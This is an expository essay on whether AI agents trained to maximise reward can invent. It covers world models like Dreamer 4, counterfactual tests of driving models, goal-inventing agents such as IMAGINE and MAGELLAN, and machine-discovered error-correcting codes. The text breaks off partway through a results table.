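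The model had therefore learned what a key press does in one place and could apply it in places it had been shown only on video. This is recombination, and it resembles that of Ólafsdóttir's rats, which had seen an arm of the track but never entered it. But a model trained only on Overworld videos did poorly when it had to continue from an image of the Nether, so the training had to include video of a place, though not actions taken there.

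The model could learn most of what it knows from video without recorded actions. When it had actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, it kept 85% of the benefit of having them for every hour on one measure and 100% on the other. This matters for learning from web videos, which rarely include a record of what the person filming did.

### How prediction errors mislead an agent

A world model is least reliable outside its training distribution, where it has had few or no examples to correct its predictions. Small errors also add up. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a whole 16-step rollout right 85% of the time, but a 300-step rollout only 5% of the time.

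Maximising reward makes this worse. Suppose an agent knows a route worth 0.5 and considers ten untried shortcuts, each really worth 0.2. The model's estimate for each shortcut is independently either 0.4 too high or 0.4 too low, with equal probability. At least one shortcut will appear to be worth 0.6 with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. The agent will therefore almost certainly abandon the route worth 0.5 for a shortcut worth 0.2, and considering more shortcuts makes this mistake even more likely.

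DreamerV3 would take the shortcut in the real game, get 0.2 and learn from it. Dreamer 4 can't do this because it doesn't play the real game during training. Hafner and colleagues instead penalise the policy for moving away from the one that copies people, which keeps its behaviour reasonable. The penalty also makes it harder for the agent to discover a strategy that no person in the recordings would have tried. This is a serious drawback for an agent that is supposed to invent, but without practice in the game it is hard to see what else would limit the errors.

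### Move 37

The most famous surprising move by an AI came from a program that didn't have this problem. In March 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaZero, played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. AlphaGo had learned from human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that some commentators thought it was a mistake. According to David Silver, who led the project and later co-wrote *Reward is enough*, AlphaGo had estimated that a person would play the move with a probability of about one in ten thousand. Its search still favoured the move, and AlphaGo won the game.

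AlphaGo's programmers gave it the rules of Go, so it could compute exactly which position any sequence of moves would produce, however unlike human play. It could still misjudge how good that position was. Dreamer has to learn what its actions lead to, so its predictions are least reliable in the unfamiliar situations where it might find something as unusual as move 37.

An agent doesn't always need to be given the rules, though. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned its own model of Go through play and became as strong as AlphaZero. It managed this because it could play as many games as it needed. An agent that has only recordings can't test moves that don't appear in them.

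### Two explanations for the same record

A world model accurate enough for planning may still be unable to answer a counterfactual question, because data about what usually happens generally do not determine what would have happened in a particular episode.

Suppose a woman drives to work on either the hill road or the river road, and each is jammed on half of all mornings. One explanation is that rain jams both roads on the same mornings. Another is that each morning an accident jams exactly one of them. She takes one road a day and records only whether it was jammed, so her records would look the same under either explanation, with half of her trips on each road delayed. This morning she took the hill road and was stuck. The river road would have been clear if accidents cause the jams, but not if rain does.

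Ten more years of diary entries would not help her, even if she chose the road each morning by tossing a coin. She needs either evidence about the other road on the same morning, such as a traffic report, or good reason to believe one of the explanations. A world model that learns only from such a diary has the same limitation, however accurately it predicts the next trip.

### The car in the side street

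Developers of world models for self-driving cars often claim that their models answer counterfactual questions. Vista's developers credit it with "counterfactual reasoning ability", and in 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo demonstrated a model that simulates a recorded drive along a different route. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested Vista and a second model, DrivingWorld.

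In a typical case, a car comes out of a side street while the test vehicle drives past at its normal speed. The question is what the camera would have filmed if the test vehicle had accelerated. This can't be observed in real traffic, so the researchers used a driving simulator where they could rerun the same scene. They ran each of 186 cases three times: once as it originally happened, once with the changed speed, and once with the changed speed but without the event, so that the other car stayed where it was.

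Each model received the first 1.5 seconds of video and the changed path, and predicted the next second. The researchers then scored whether its video was closer to the true answer or to the version without the event. If d is 1 minus the similarity of those two reference videos to each other, the score is

(similarity to the true answer − similarity to the version without the event + d) / 2d

A prediction scores 1 if it matches the true answer, 0 if it matches the version without the event, and 0.5 if it is halfway between them. For example, if the two reference videos have a similarity of 0.8, d is 0.2. A prediction with a similarity of 0.85 to the true answer and 0.93 to the version without the event then scores (0.85 − 0.93 + 0.2) / 0.4, or 0.30.

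Zhang and colleagues also tried giving the models the recording of what actually happened during that second. They estimated the distance to everything in each frame, worked out how it would have looked from the vehicle's new position, and let the world model fill in the gaps. This follows Pearl's three steps, because the recording provides evidence about the hidden conditions of that episode. The table gives the average scores on one of their two similarity measures.

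| Event | Vista, without recording | Vista, with recording | DrivingWorld, without recording | DrivingWorld, with recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car leaves a side street | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Car ahead cuts in | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Car ahead brakes | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| All cases | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

On the other measure, the overall scores rose from 0.33 to 0.65 for Vista and from 0.24 to 0.64 for DrivingWorld. But the world models contributed little to this improvement. The scores were already 0.65 to 0.68 when the researchers only moved the recorded scene to the new viewpoint and left the gaps as the models had first predicted them. The models' further processing mainly made the picture look better.

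The main score also seems to depend more on whether a car appears in roughly the right place than on whether the video shows what happened in that episode. When the researchers used a recording of a similar event from a different case, the score was still 0.62 for Vista and 0.64 for DrivingWorld, close to the results with the right recording in the same test. A separate measure of visual difference did detect the wrong recording.

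A model could predict well and still score low without the recording, because nothing in the first 1.5 seconds showed that the car would pull out. A human driver couldn't have known it either. The developers were wrong to call a plausible future a counterfactual. For planning, a plausible future is the right thing to predict, because the real outcome doesn't exist yet. The test was also narrow, since the other cars followed a fixed script and could not react to the change. Over a longer period, the other cars would react, and copying their recorded movements would give the wrong answer.

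### Learning to carry over the unknown part

*Counterfactual reasoning* (Miller, Schölkopf and Guo, 2025) tested whether neural networks can learn the calculation. The task had the same structure as the tomato plant example in the opening section, but used only numbers. In each problem, y = βx + u, where β is fixed and u varies between examples. The network receives a series of x and y pairs, then a pointer to one of them and a new value of x. It must calculate what y would have been for that example with the new x.

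β was 2 in the plant's equation, but the network has to work out β from all the pairs, then find the right example and carry over that example's u.

All four types of network they compared learned to do this. A small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, was the most accurate and needed the fewest examples. A transformer without attention, the mechanism that retrieves information from earlier in the input, did no better than guessing the average. Networks with the same total number of attention units made smaller errors when the units were spread over more layers. Training on more varied problems also helped, even when the test problems came from a different distribution.

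However, Miller and colleagues had trained the networks on the correct counterfactual answers, which real records never contain. Every problem also followed the rule that u stays the same when x changes, and the driver with two roads lacks such a rule. The result shows that these networks can learn to compute a counterfactual when their training supplies the right assumptions, but not whether they could find those assumptions in ordinary data.

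### Where the reward and the tasks come from

Dreamer's world model isn't tied to a particular goal. As Oh explains, an agent that has learned how its environment works can use the same model for another task once someone redefines the reward. Dreamer can predict many states it has never encountered, but it evaluates all of them with a reward its designers chose.

Dreamer 4's designers chose much more than the final reward. They defined 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore and placing a furnace, and wrote a list of 25 instructions that led the agent to the diamond. The list begins with collecting ten logs and making twenty planks. Dreamer 4 didn't have to work out that it would need an iron pickaxe, because the list specified when to make one.

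People's division of the task into steps raised the agent's success rate at making an iron pickaxe more than training on imagined rollouts did. An agent built on Dreamer 4's world model and trained to imitate people made the pickaxe in 0.1% of episodes without assigned tasks and in 16.9% with them. Training on imagined rollouts then raised this to 29.0%.

Hafner and colleagues suggest that future versions could discover their own subgoals for a long task, but these would still be instrumental goals. Oh lists autonomous goal formation among the major challenges remaining for AI. If one of Dreamer 4's rollouts contained an unusual bridge, the agent would have no reason to build it unless someone had made building bridges a task.

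## IMAGINE: an agent that makes up goals from language

Dreamer 4 depends on its designers for new tasks, but other researchers have built agents that generate, choose and pursue their own goals. They call these agents autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal". Earlier autotelic agents either had a list of goals written by hand or took their goals from states like those they had already encountered. IMAGINE, which a team at the French research institute Inria presented in 2020, makes up goals by rearranging words. Its designers controlled every sentence it heard, so they could check whether it aimed at a result that nobody had described to it and then achieved it.

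### Goals that come from the past

An agent with many goals needs a goal-conditioned policy, which chooses an action based on the current state and the goal. Training one is slow if reward comes only with success, because the agent rarely succeeds at first. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) found a way to learn from failure. For example, a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net now knows how to score in a net a little further to the right.

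The same step works for an agent with three switches, each set to 0 or 1. The switches start at 000, and the goal is 111. The agent flips one switch at a time and gets a reward of 0 if the flip reaches the goal and −1 otherwise.

| Step | Action | New state | Reward if the goal is 111 | Reward if the goal is 001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flip the first switch | 100 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | flip the third switch | 101 | −1 | −1 |
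| 3 | flip the first switch | 001 | −1 | 0 |

The agent stores this attempt twice, once with its real goal and once as though 001 had been its goal. This relabelling works because the goal influenced which switches the agent flipped, but not what happened when it flipped them. Relabelling increased the number of switches with which the agent could learn the task from 13 to 50. Fifty switches have about a quadrillion arrangements, so the agent must have learned to reach many that it had never visited, although every relabelled goal was a state it had visited. Researchers still use the method, for example in *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026).

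*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes Go-Explore, a program that keeps an archive of the states it has visited. It picks one, goes back to it, and only then tries random actions, adding any new states to the archive. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, it averaged 43,791 points, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier program and 4,753 for an average person. Go-Explore reaches many new states, but only by chance, because it aims only for states already in its archive.

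Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, came closer to an agent that aims at something new. Their method, RIG, trains a network to compress camera images into short lists of numbers. The agent sets itself a goal by drawing a random list from the range that its past images occupy. It gets more reward the closer the list for its current image is to the goal. A robot that has pushed a cup to many places on a table might draw a goal that places the cup between two of them. This resembles Hume's missing shade of blue, since the agent fills a gap between familiar cases. But the goals still come from a model of what the agent has already seen. *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (2025) points out that some of them are also physically implausible or out of reach.

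### A hand, some objects and a talkative partner

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, wanted an agent that could set goals beyond its experience. Their agent, IMAGINE, controls a hand that can move, pick things up and let them go in a simple two-dimensional world called Playground. Each scene contains three objects, such as a dog, a cactus, a sofa or some water. Animals grow if the hand brings them food or water. Plants grow only with water, and furniture never grows.

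The agent has a partner, a simple program that stands in for a parent. After each attempt, the partner describes what the agent has done, in sentences such as "grasp red cat" or "grow blue lion". It never gives instructions or rewards. The researchers defined 256 achievable goals and reserved 64 of them for testing by barring the partner from mentioning them. The reserved goals included growing a tree or any other named plant.

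Training repeats five steps:

1. Choose a goal. The agent picks a sentence at random from those it has heard and, later, those it has made up. The partner then sets out a scene that contains the objects it needs.
2. Act. The policy takes the goal and the scene, and moves the hand.
3. Listen. The partner describes the result, and the agent adds any new sentences to its list of goals.
4. Learn to judge. The agent trains a reward function to predict whether a sentence is true of a scene. The partner's sentences count as true, and all the other sentences it has used before count as false.
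5. Learn to act. The agent goes back over stored attempts, relabels them with goals that the reward function considers achieved, and trains its policy on the resulting rewards.

The reward function gives each object its own score between 0 and 1, and counts the goal as achieved if any score is above 0.5. Suppose the goal is "grasp any red thing", and the scene contains a red cat in the hand, a blue cat and a red lamp. Scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 would count as success because the first is above 0.5. Because the same small network scores every object, it can apply what it learns about cats to lamps.

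IMAGINE is unusual because, in step 4, the agent has to learn from descriptions what counts as achieving a goal, whereas Dreamer's designers decided what earned a reward. The agent can then judge whether it has achieved goals its partner has never mentioned, although it may judge wrongly.

### Swapping words

To make up a goal, the agent looks for two sentences that differ in one word. It treats the two differing words as interchangeable and swaps them in other sentences.

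| Sentences the agent has heard | Interchangeable words | Sentence it changes | New goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grasp red lion, grow red lion | grasp, grow | grasp green tree | grow green tree | achievable |
| grasp red lion, grow red lion | grasp, grow | grasp red lamp | grow red lamp | impossible |
| grasp red cat, grasp any cat | red, any | grasp any blue thing | grasp red blue thing | meaningless |

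The rule produces 136 new sentences from all those the partner can say. Of these, 56 are among the 64 test goals, and the other 80 describe impossible goals or make no sense.

The eight test goals that the rule misses all contain the word "flower", which the partner never says. The agent encounters flowers in its scenes, but the rule only swaps words the agent has heard. IMAGINE can therefore recombine those words into new goals but cannot add a new word.

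### How the agent learned to water plants

In new scenes, the agent achieved about 95% of the goals its partner had described. On the test goals, agents that made up goals succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 51% for agents that did not, averaged over ten runs. Even without making up goals, then, the agent could achieve many goals described in unfamiliar sentences. Making up goals helped because it let the agent practise them.

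Practicing some made-up goals also helped the agent with others. When Colas and colleagues let it make up only half as many goals, it did about as well on the plant-growing goals it had not made up as on those it had. It did better on both than an agent that made up none.

The agent had learned from its partner's descriptions that animals grow, but the partner never told it that plants do. Before it made up goals, it treated plants like animals, bringing food and water equally often when the researchers asked it to grow a plant. Then it began to set itself goals such as "grow green tree". Food never made the tree grow, so the agent's reward function counted those attempts as failures. Water did make it grow, and the agent gradually switched to water.

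Nobody corrected the agent, so its way of judging success must have been more accurate than its behaviour. When the goal is to grow something, the reward function responds mainly to a change in the object's size, which works for both plants and animals even though they need different supplies. If the agent had instead learned that growing something means bringing it food or water, it would have counted every delivery of food as a success and never found its mistake. An agent can therefore learn from a goal it made up only if it can recognise success better than it can achieve it.

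The partner did help in one way, by making sure the scene contained water whenever the agent set out to grow a plant. The agent may also have watered a plant by chance before it thought of growing one. But it adopted the goal without being told it was achievable, and it learned how to achieve it on its own.

The researchers measured exploration by counting how often the agent did something a person would consider purposeful, such as bringing water to a plant. Agents that made up goals did more of the things their partner had never mentioned than agents that didn't make up goals, and about as many of the things the partner had mentioned.

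These results depended on the policy handling each object separately, because making up goals is of little use to an agent that can't generalise from what it already knows. When Colas and colleagues used a policy that took in the whole scene at once, the agent achieved 15% of the test goals with made-up goals and 17% without them, which is no real difference.

### Trying to grow a lamp

IMAGINE also tries to grow furniture by bringing it food and water. It combines descriptions it has received, such as growing lions and grasping lamps, into new goals such as growing lamps, and none of those descriptions rules that goal out.

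These impossible goals did little harm. The researchers compared IMAGINE with a version that made up only achievable goals, including the eight about flowers, and the two did about equally well on the test. But when they added random strings of words to the agent's goals, it no longer did significantly better than an agent without made-up goals.

The impossible goals also led to exploration that the achievable ones did not. The version that made up only achievable goals had no reason to bring water to a lamp, and did so no more often than an agent that made up no goals. Leaving lamps alone seems like an advantage only if you already know that they do not grow. The agent can't know this in advance, and in a slightly different world it might have discovered something by trying.

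Colas and colleagues compare this behaviour to a child trying to feed a doll. The comparison seems too generous, because the child usually knows that she is pretending, whereas IMAGINE is actually trying to make the lamp grow. It doesn't learn from its failures that lamps cannot grow, and "grow red lamp" stays on its list of goals however often it fails.

### Choosing the goals on which the agent is improving

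An agent can avoid wasting time on lamps by preferring goals on which it is making progress. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, applied this idea to an agent built on a small language model. For each goal g, their method estimates the agent's present chance of success, C_now(g), and compares it with the estimate from some time earlier:

learning progress(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

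The agent then chooses goals in proportion to their learning progress. Because the formula ignores whether progress is positive or negative, the agent also returns to goals it is forgetting. At first all its choices are random, but by the end of training only a fifth are. With four goals, the last stage might look like this.

| Goal | Success earlier | Success now | Learning progress | Chance of choosing it |
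|---|---|---|---|---|
| pick up a cow | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 5% |
| grow a plant | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 65% |
| grow a lion, with everything it needs | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 25% |
| grow a lion, with no water in the scene | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% |

The agent rarely chooses the first goal, because it has already mastered it, or the last, because it is making no progress on it. It chooses growing a plant 65% of the time, which is 0.8 × 0.30/0.40 from its deliberate choices plus 0.2 × 1/4 from its random ones.

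Gaven and colleagues tested the method in Little-Zoo, a text version of Playground in which the agent needs water to get plants and needs plants to grow animals. They used 25,000 goals, of which 80% were impossible and only 0.1%, or about 25, involved growing a carnivore. An agent that chose goals at random would try to grow a carnivore about once in a thousand attempts.

Over eight runs of 500,000 attempts each, MAGELLAN was the only method that reached at least 90% success on every type of goal without help from experts. A method that used groups of goals sorted by experts learned faster, mainly because the experts had put all the impossible goals in one group, which was easy to ignore.

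MAGELLAN did not need the groups because it estimates success with a language model, which places goals with similar meanings close together. When the agent gets better at growing one plant, the estimates for other plants rise too. On goals the agent had never practised, MAGELLAN's average error was 0.11, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately and assumed zero success on any new goal. MAGELLAN's estimates for growing carnivores were much worse, with an average error of 0.30.

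However, an achievable goal that the agent has never achieved may show no progress, just like an impossible one. Learning progress then gives the agent no reason to try the goal, so the agent must either choose it at random or first make progress on a similar goal. DreamerV3 had much the same problem with getting its first diamond. The rule also favours whatever the agent can learn fastest, which may not be worth learning. And MAGELLAN only chooses from goals that the researchers supply, so it doesn't explain how an agent could come up with its own.

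### Language models that suggest goals

The word-swapping rule can produce only slight variations on familiar sentences. A later paper, *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023), replaced both the rule and the partner with ChatGPT. Its agent, LMA3, works in a text-based kitchen. After each attempt, the language model lists up to ten things the agent has achieved. It also suggests new goals that combine two to four things the agent can already do, and judges whether the agent has succeeded. One suggested goal was to fry a yellow potato, roast a red apple and serve both on a dining chair.

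LMA3 collected about 9,000 different goals in 10,000 attempts, whereas the researchers' own list for the same kitchen had 69. But the 9,000 goals describe things the agent had already done, so collecting them is closer to hindsight relabelling than to invention, and some differ only in wording. Asking the language model to suggest new goals made the collection only slightly more varied. Nearly all of the model's more complicated suggestions were for some kind of meal, which Colas and colleagues attribute to the kitchen being a narrow setting.

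The language model also made mistakes as a judge. In a check of 100 attempts, it missed 9% of the real successes and accepted 9% of the failures. These errors matter most for difficult goals. If an agent succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, a judge with these error rates would accept about 9 of the 10 successes and 8 of the 90 failures, so nearly half of the successes the agent learns from would be false.

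It is also harder to tell which goals are new to LMA3. The researchers knew every sentence IMAGINE had received, but LMA3 relies on ChatGPT, which had learned from a huge amount of text, much of which must have been about cooking. So although LMA3 has a wider range of goals, IMAGINE is a clearer test of whether an agent can make up new ones.

A language model can also write the rule for success as a program, much as Davidson and colleagues did by hand for the games that people invented. In *Autotelic LLM-Based Exploration for Goal-Conditioned RL*, by Pourcel, Carta and colleagues (2024), a language model writes goals as code, taking into account how difficult and learnable they are likely to be. The agent then uses learning progress to choose among them, practising those on which it is improving. In preliminary tests, more of these goals were learnable than those from an adapted version of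 an earlier system. Unlike Davidson's generator, this system uses the agent's own results to help determine which goals it pursues.

According to *Is this machine playing?* (2026), other recent systems also use language models to generate training problems, but filter or optimise them with explicit measures of interest, rewards or programs that check the answers. Researchers rely on language models for this partly because they expect them to have learned what people find interesting. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) found that most of the models they tested chose goals quite differently from people, which gives reason to doubt that expectation.

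### Designed agents and brought-up children

A critic could say that IMAGINE's goals aren't really its own, because its designers wrote the word-swapping rule, programmed the partner and decided that half of the agent's goals would be made up. On this view, the agent is only carrying out a more complicated assignment.

The usual reply is that human goals have similar origins. Colas and colleagues argued in 2023 that other people influence most of the goals we care about, such as finishing college or learning the piano. In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021), Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues describe how tutors try to keep children working on a set task rather than one of their own. They also argue that an agent free of all outside influence would be useless and perhaps dangerous, so they call an agent autonomous if it sets its own goals and learns to achieve them from its own signals.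 The preference for learning progress also has a human counterpart. Gaven and colleagues cite experiments in which people free to choose their activities used their own sense of progress to decide what to practise.

The reply works well for the partner. Children also learn what they can do in the world from what adults tell them, and we don't conclude that their later plans belong to their parents. IMAGINE can also do without most of the partner's descriptions. When it received them only during the first tenth of training, it still did better on the test goals than an agent that heard descriptions throughout but never made up goals.

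The comparison with children works less well for the word-swapping rule. Children learn partly by substituting words in familiar phrases, and the researchers modelled the rule on this, but IMAGINE has no other way to make up goals. Once its partner has said everything it can say, the agent can make up only 136 more sentences, and its designers could list them all. Nobody could list every goal a child might make up, because children pick up new words, coin some of their own and change the rules of a game halfway through.

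IMAGINE also doesn't weigh its goals against each other. It picks them at random, so it may try to grow a tree in one attempt and pick up a sofa in the next. The woman who takes up the cello at fifty has weighed it against other things she could do with her evenings. MAGELLAN improves on chance by choosing goals according to learning progress, but its designers chose that criterion, and it can't decide that something else matters more.

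Even so, the agent both produced and selected "grow green tree", so the goal was self-generated. IMAGINE learns by maximising reward throughout, but it attaches the reward to sentences it has made up, so it could pursue a result that its partner had never mentioned. This runs against Glukhov's expectation that an agent that maximises reward can only improve on its past. The agent had a description of the result, a way of telling when the description had come true, and thousands of attempts in which to find the water. It did not picture a larger tree or plan how to get one.

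## Error-correcting codes: improvement or invention

IMAGINE learned to grow trees in a toy world, a modest achievement compared with error-correcting block codes, Glukhov's main example of an invention. He argues that optimisation can determine how many times to repeat a message but could never lead to block codes, because "inventions are human creations". This claim can be checked because researchers have trained machines to produce such codes.

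### Repeating a message or checking it

Suppose each bit has a 1% chance of flipping on its way to the receiver. Four unprotected bits all arrive intact with probability 0.99⁴, so the message fails 3.9% of the time. If the sender sends each bit three times, the receiver can take a majority vote. The vote is wrong only if at least two of the three copies flip, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The whole message then fails about 0.12% of the time, but it takes 12 bits instead of four.

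In the late 1940s Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, devised a code that adds three check bits to four bits of data. It can correct any single flip, so it fails only if two or more of the seven bits flip. If each bit independently has a 1% chance of flipping, the probability of failure is 1 − 0.99⁷ − 7 × 0.01 × 0.99⁶, or about 0.20%.

| Scheme | Bits sent | Messages that fail |
|---|---|---|
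| Bare | 4 | 3.9% |
| Three copies of each bit | 12 | 0.12% |
| Five copies of each bit | 20 | 0.004% |
| Hamming's code | 7 | 0.20% |

Glukhov describes the number of copies as a trade-off, because each extra copy reduces errors but raises the cost of sending the message. Suppose sending a bit costs one cent and a failed message costs ten dollars. The average cost per message is 43 cents with no repetition, 13 cents with three copies, 20 cents with five, and 9 cents with Hamming's code. An optimiser that can change only the number of copies will choose three and never reach Hamming's code, because no number of copies produces it.

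He is also right that the best choice depends on the circumstances. If a failed message costs a hundred dollars, sending five copies becomes the cheapest option, ahead of Hamming's code. Someone has to set these prices before an optimiser can start.

### Three checks that locate an error

Hamming's code has seven numbered positions, with data bits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 and check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4. The sender sets each check bit so that its group contains an even number of 1s.

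| Check bit | Positions in its group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

To send the data 1011, the sender transmits 0110011. Suppose the sixth bit flips and the receiver gets 0110001. The first group now contains two 1s, so it passes. The second contains three and the third contains one, so both fail. The check bits for the failed groups are in positions 2 and 4, and adding these gives 6, the position of the error. Three checks can pass or fail in eight patterns, exactly enough for an error in any of the seven positions or no error. But if two bits flip, the checks point to a third position that was correct.

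Triple repetition is the smallest Hamming code, which counts against Glukhov's view that repetition and block codes differ in kind, not just in degree. With only two checks, the Hamming rule gives a block of three positions, with the data in position 3. Each check bit has to equal the data bit, so the sender transmits three copies of it. An optimiser that could change the number of checks could therefore get from one scheme to the other, although someone would still have to give it the rule.

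### A network that only had to reconstruct messages

Five years before Glukhov's claim, O'Shea and Hoydis (2017) trained a machine to code messages without giving it any such rule. In *An Introduction to Deep Learning for the Physical Layer*, they treated the sender, the noisy channel and the receiver as one neural network, an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input.

1. The sender receives one of 16 messages, the number that four bits can express. Two layers of the network turn it into seven numbers with a fixed total energy.
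2. The channel adds random noise to each number.
3. The receiver uses two more layers to turn the noisy numbers into a probability for each of the 16 messages.

The network has 791 adjustable parameters. Training reduces a penalty, −log(p), where p is the probability that the receiver gives to the message actually sent. The penalty is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. It has no term for checks or codes, and the researchers showed the network no examples of either. The trained network nevertheless had the same error rate as Hamming's code with the best possible decoder.

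That doesn't prove the network had found Hamming's code, because it sent real numbers instead of bits. Sending real numbers can be an advantage. When O'Shea and Hoydis had a network send eight bits in eight transmissions, which leaves no room for check bits, it still made fewer errors than a system that sends each bit separately.

*Learning Binary Autoencoder-Based Codes with Progressive Training* (Ninkovic and Vukobratovic, 2025) is a closer comparison because it used bits and random flips. Networks are hard to train on bits because a small change in a parameter usually changes no bits, which gives no indication of how to adjust the parameter. The researchers let the network send real numbers for the first 95 rounds of training, then rounded its signals to two values for another 55.

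The network ended up with a shifted Hamming code, meaning that flipping the same positions in all its codewords turns them into a Hamming code. Each codeword differs from seven others in three places, from seven in four places and from one in all seven, as in Hamming's code. There are about 10²⁰ ways to choose 16 codewords from the 128 strings of seven bits, and only 240 of them give a code that can correct any one flipped bit.

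So optimisation can lead to the same code that Hamming devised. But the network produces only a table of 16 codewords, while Hamming had a rule that works for any number of checks. The network also needs a separate input for every possible message, which means 16 inputs for four bits and over a billion for thirty. A longer code would require training a new network.

### Building quantum codes one gate at a time

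Glukhov's claim covers any agent trained to optimise a single reward, but an autoencoder isn't a reinforcement learning agent. In *Simultaneous Discovery of Quantum Error Correction Codes and Encoders*, Olle, Zen and colleagues (2023) trained reinforcement learning agents to discover codes for quantum computers, which store data in qubits. A qubit can flip like an ordinary bit, but it can also have a phase error, or both errors at once.

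Quantum codes have checks too. The agent starts with unprotected qubits and adds one gate, or elementary operation, at a time. After each gate it receives a description of the current checks and the reward

r = −(λ₁K₁ + λ₂K₂ + ...)

Here K is 0 for an error that the checks detect or that does no harm, and 1 for any other error. The weight λ is larger for more dangerous errors. The reward is negative until the code deals with every error on the list, and then it is zero. Slower progress gives a lower total reward, so the agent also learns to use few gates.

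The list includes all errors that affect fewer qubits than the code's target distance, which is the smallest number of affected qubits that can cause undetected harm. For five qubits and a distance of 3, the list has 106 entries, with one for no error, 15 for errors in one qubit and 90 for errors in two. For the largest distance-5 code the agents built, which uses 15 qubits, the list has 123,841 entries.

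The agents had no known codes to learn from, yet they rediscovered the five-qubit code, the smallest that can correct any error in a single qubit, and well-known codes with seven and nine qubits. They also built codes with up to 20 qubits. Olle and colleagues trained another 10,240 agents to store three qubits of data in nine. Of these, 9,574 succeeded, and their codes fell into 13 families. The *Handbook of Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) lists 13 codes as found by reinforcement learning. An agent that maximises a single reward can therefore construct block codes, so Glukhov's claim is wrong as he stated it.

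People gave the agents a lot of help, though, by choosing the size and distance of each code, the available gates, which qubits the gates could connect and the kinds of noise. *Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Technology* (2026) describes two earlier projects that differed in how much help people gave the agents. In 2018 Fösel and colleagues trained an agent to find complete strategies for protecting qubits. According to Olle and colleagues, it used no human knowledge of error correction but could handle only a few qubits. In 2019 Nautrup and colleagues gave their agent an existing type of code to modify, and it reached up to 70 qubits of data storage.

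In *Discovering highly efficient low-weight quantum error-correcting codes with reinforcement learning*, He and Liu (2025) started their agent from codes that already had the right distance. The agent only had to reduce the number of qubits in each check, and it found many new codes. These projects differ in other ways, but they suggest that agents get further when people narrow the search.

### New records in 2026

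The agents mostly rediscovered codes or built small ones. In *Evolving Towards Better Codes*, Seddas, Shashkov and colleagues (2026) tried to beat the best known codes for ordinary bits, which coding theorists record in tables. A code's distance is the smallest number of positions in which two of its codewords differ. For codes that store 21 bits of data in 172 bits, the best distance in the tables was 64. Their code has a distance of 66, so it can correct any 32 flipped bits instead of 31.

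The system uses a language model to write programs that search for codes. An exact calculation ranks the codes by distance and breaks ties in favor of the code with fewer codewords at that distance from a given codeword. Distance rises only in whole steps, so without the tie-break the search would often have no sign of progress. The best programs become starting points for new ones. The system found seven record codes, which together improve 22 entries in the tables, and the tables' maintainer checked them.

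As far as the tables show, no one had found these codes before, so the model can't simply have copied them from its training data. Some of the programs also start from a plan. One call to the model diagnoses the current code, a second compares possible constructions and chooses one, and a third writes the program that carries it out. This process is closer to Marx's architect than the autoencoder is, because the model describes the construction before the code exists.

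People again supplied a great deal, including 87 ready-made functions from coding theory and a hint about where to look. The hint for the 172-bit code came from number theory. The expression x⁸⁵ − 1 splits into factors of degree 1, 4 and 8, and 1 + 4 + 8 + 8 is 21. The researchers therefore suggested starting from codes made of two 85-bit blocks, in which shifting both blocks together turns one codeword into another. Without new ideas, the model tended to get stuck and often returned the code it had been given.

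However, the elaborate system may matter less than it seems. When Seddas and colleagues simply asked the language model GPT-6 Astra for a 172-bit code, its best code had a distance of 65, which also exceeded the value in the tables. For 200 bits, the model matched the system's record distance of 77.

Weindel and Heckel (2025), in *LLM-Guided Search for Deletion-Correcting Codes*, used a language model to search for rules for building codes, which are more general than a single record code. The codes were for channels that delete bits, which moves all later bits up a place. The model writes a function that gives each string a priority, and a fixed procedure adds strings to the code in that order, skipping any that could be confused with one already chosen. The search rediscovered a construction that mathematicians believe is the best for a single deleted bit. Because the construction had already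 been published, the model may have learned it from its training data, so the rediscovery is weaker evidence of invention than a record code.

### When the measure of success misleads the search

Olle's agents and Seddas's programs both improved whatever measure their designers gave them. *OmniQEC* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of measure matters. Researchers often score quantum codes by kd²/n, where n is the number of qubits in the code, k is the number of qubits of data and d is the distance. This score takes seconds to compute, while simulating the circuits that would run the code on noisy hardware can take hours. The simulation, however, estimates how often the stored data would be corrupted.

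The researchers had three language models search for codes in four known families. Each model searched with feedback from both the score and the simulations, with feedback from the score alone, and with no feedback. The table shows the average result for the five best codes at the end of each search. On its scale, 3 means an error rate of one in a thousand and 5 means one in a hundred thousand.

| Language model | Score and simulations | Score alone | No feedback |
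|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.61 | 2.14 | 3.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.17 | 3.20 | 4.25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.07 | 0.84 | 2.83 |

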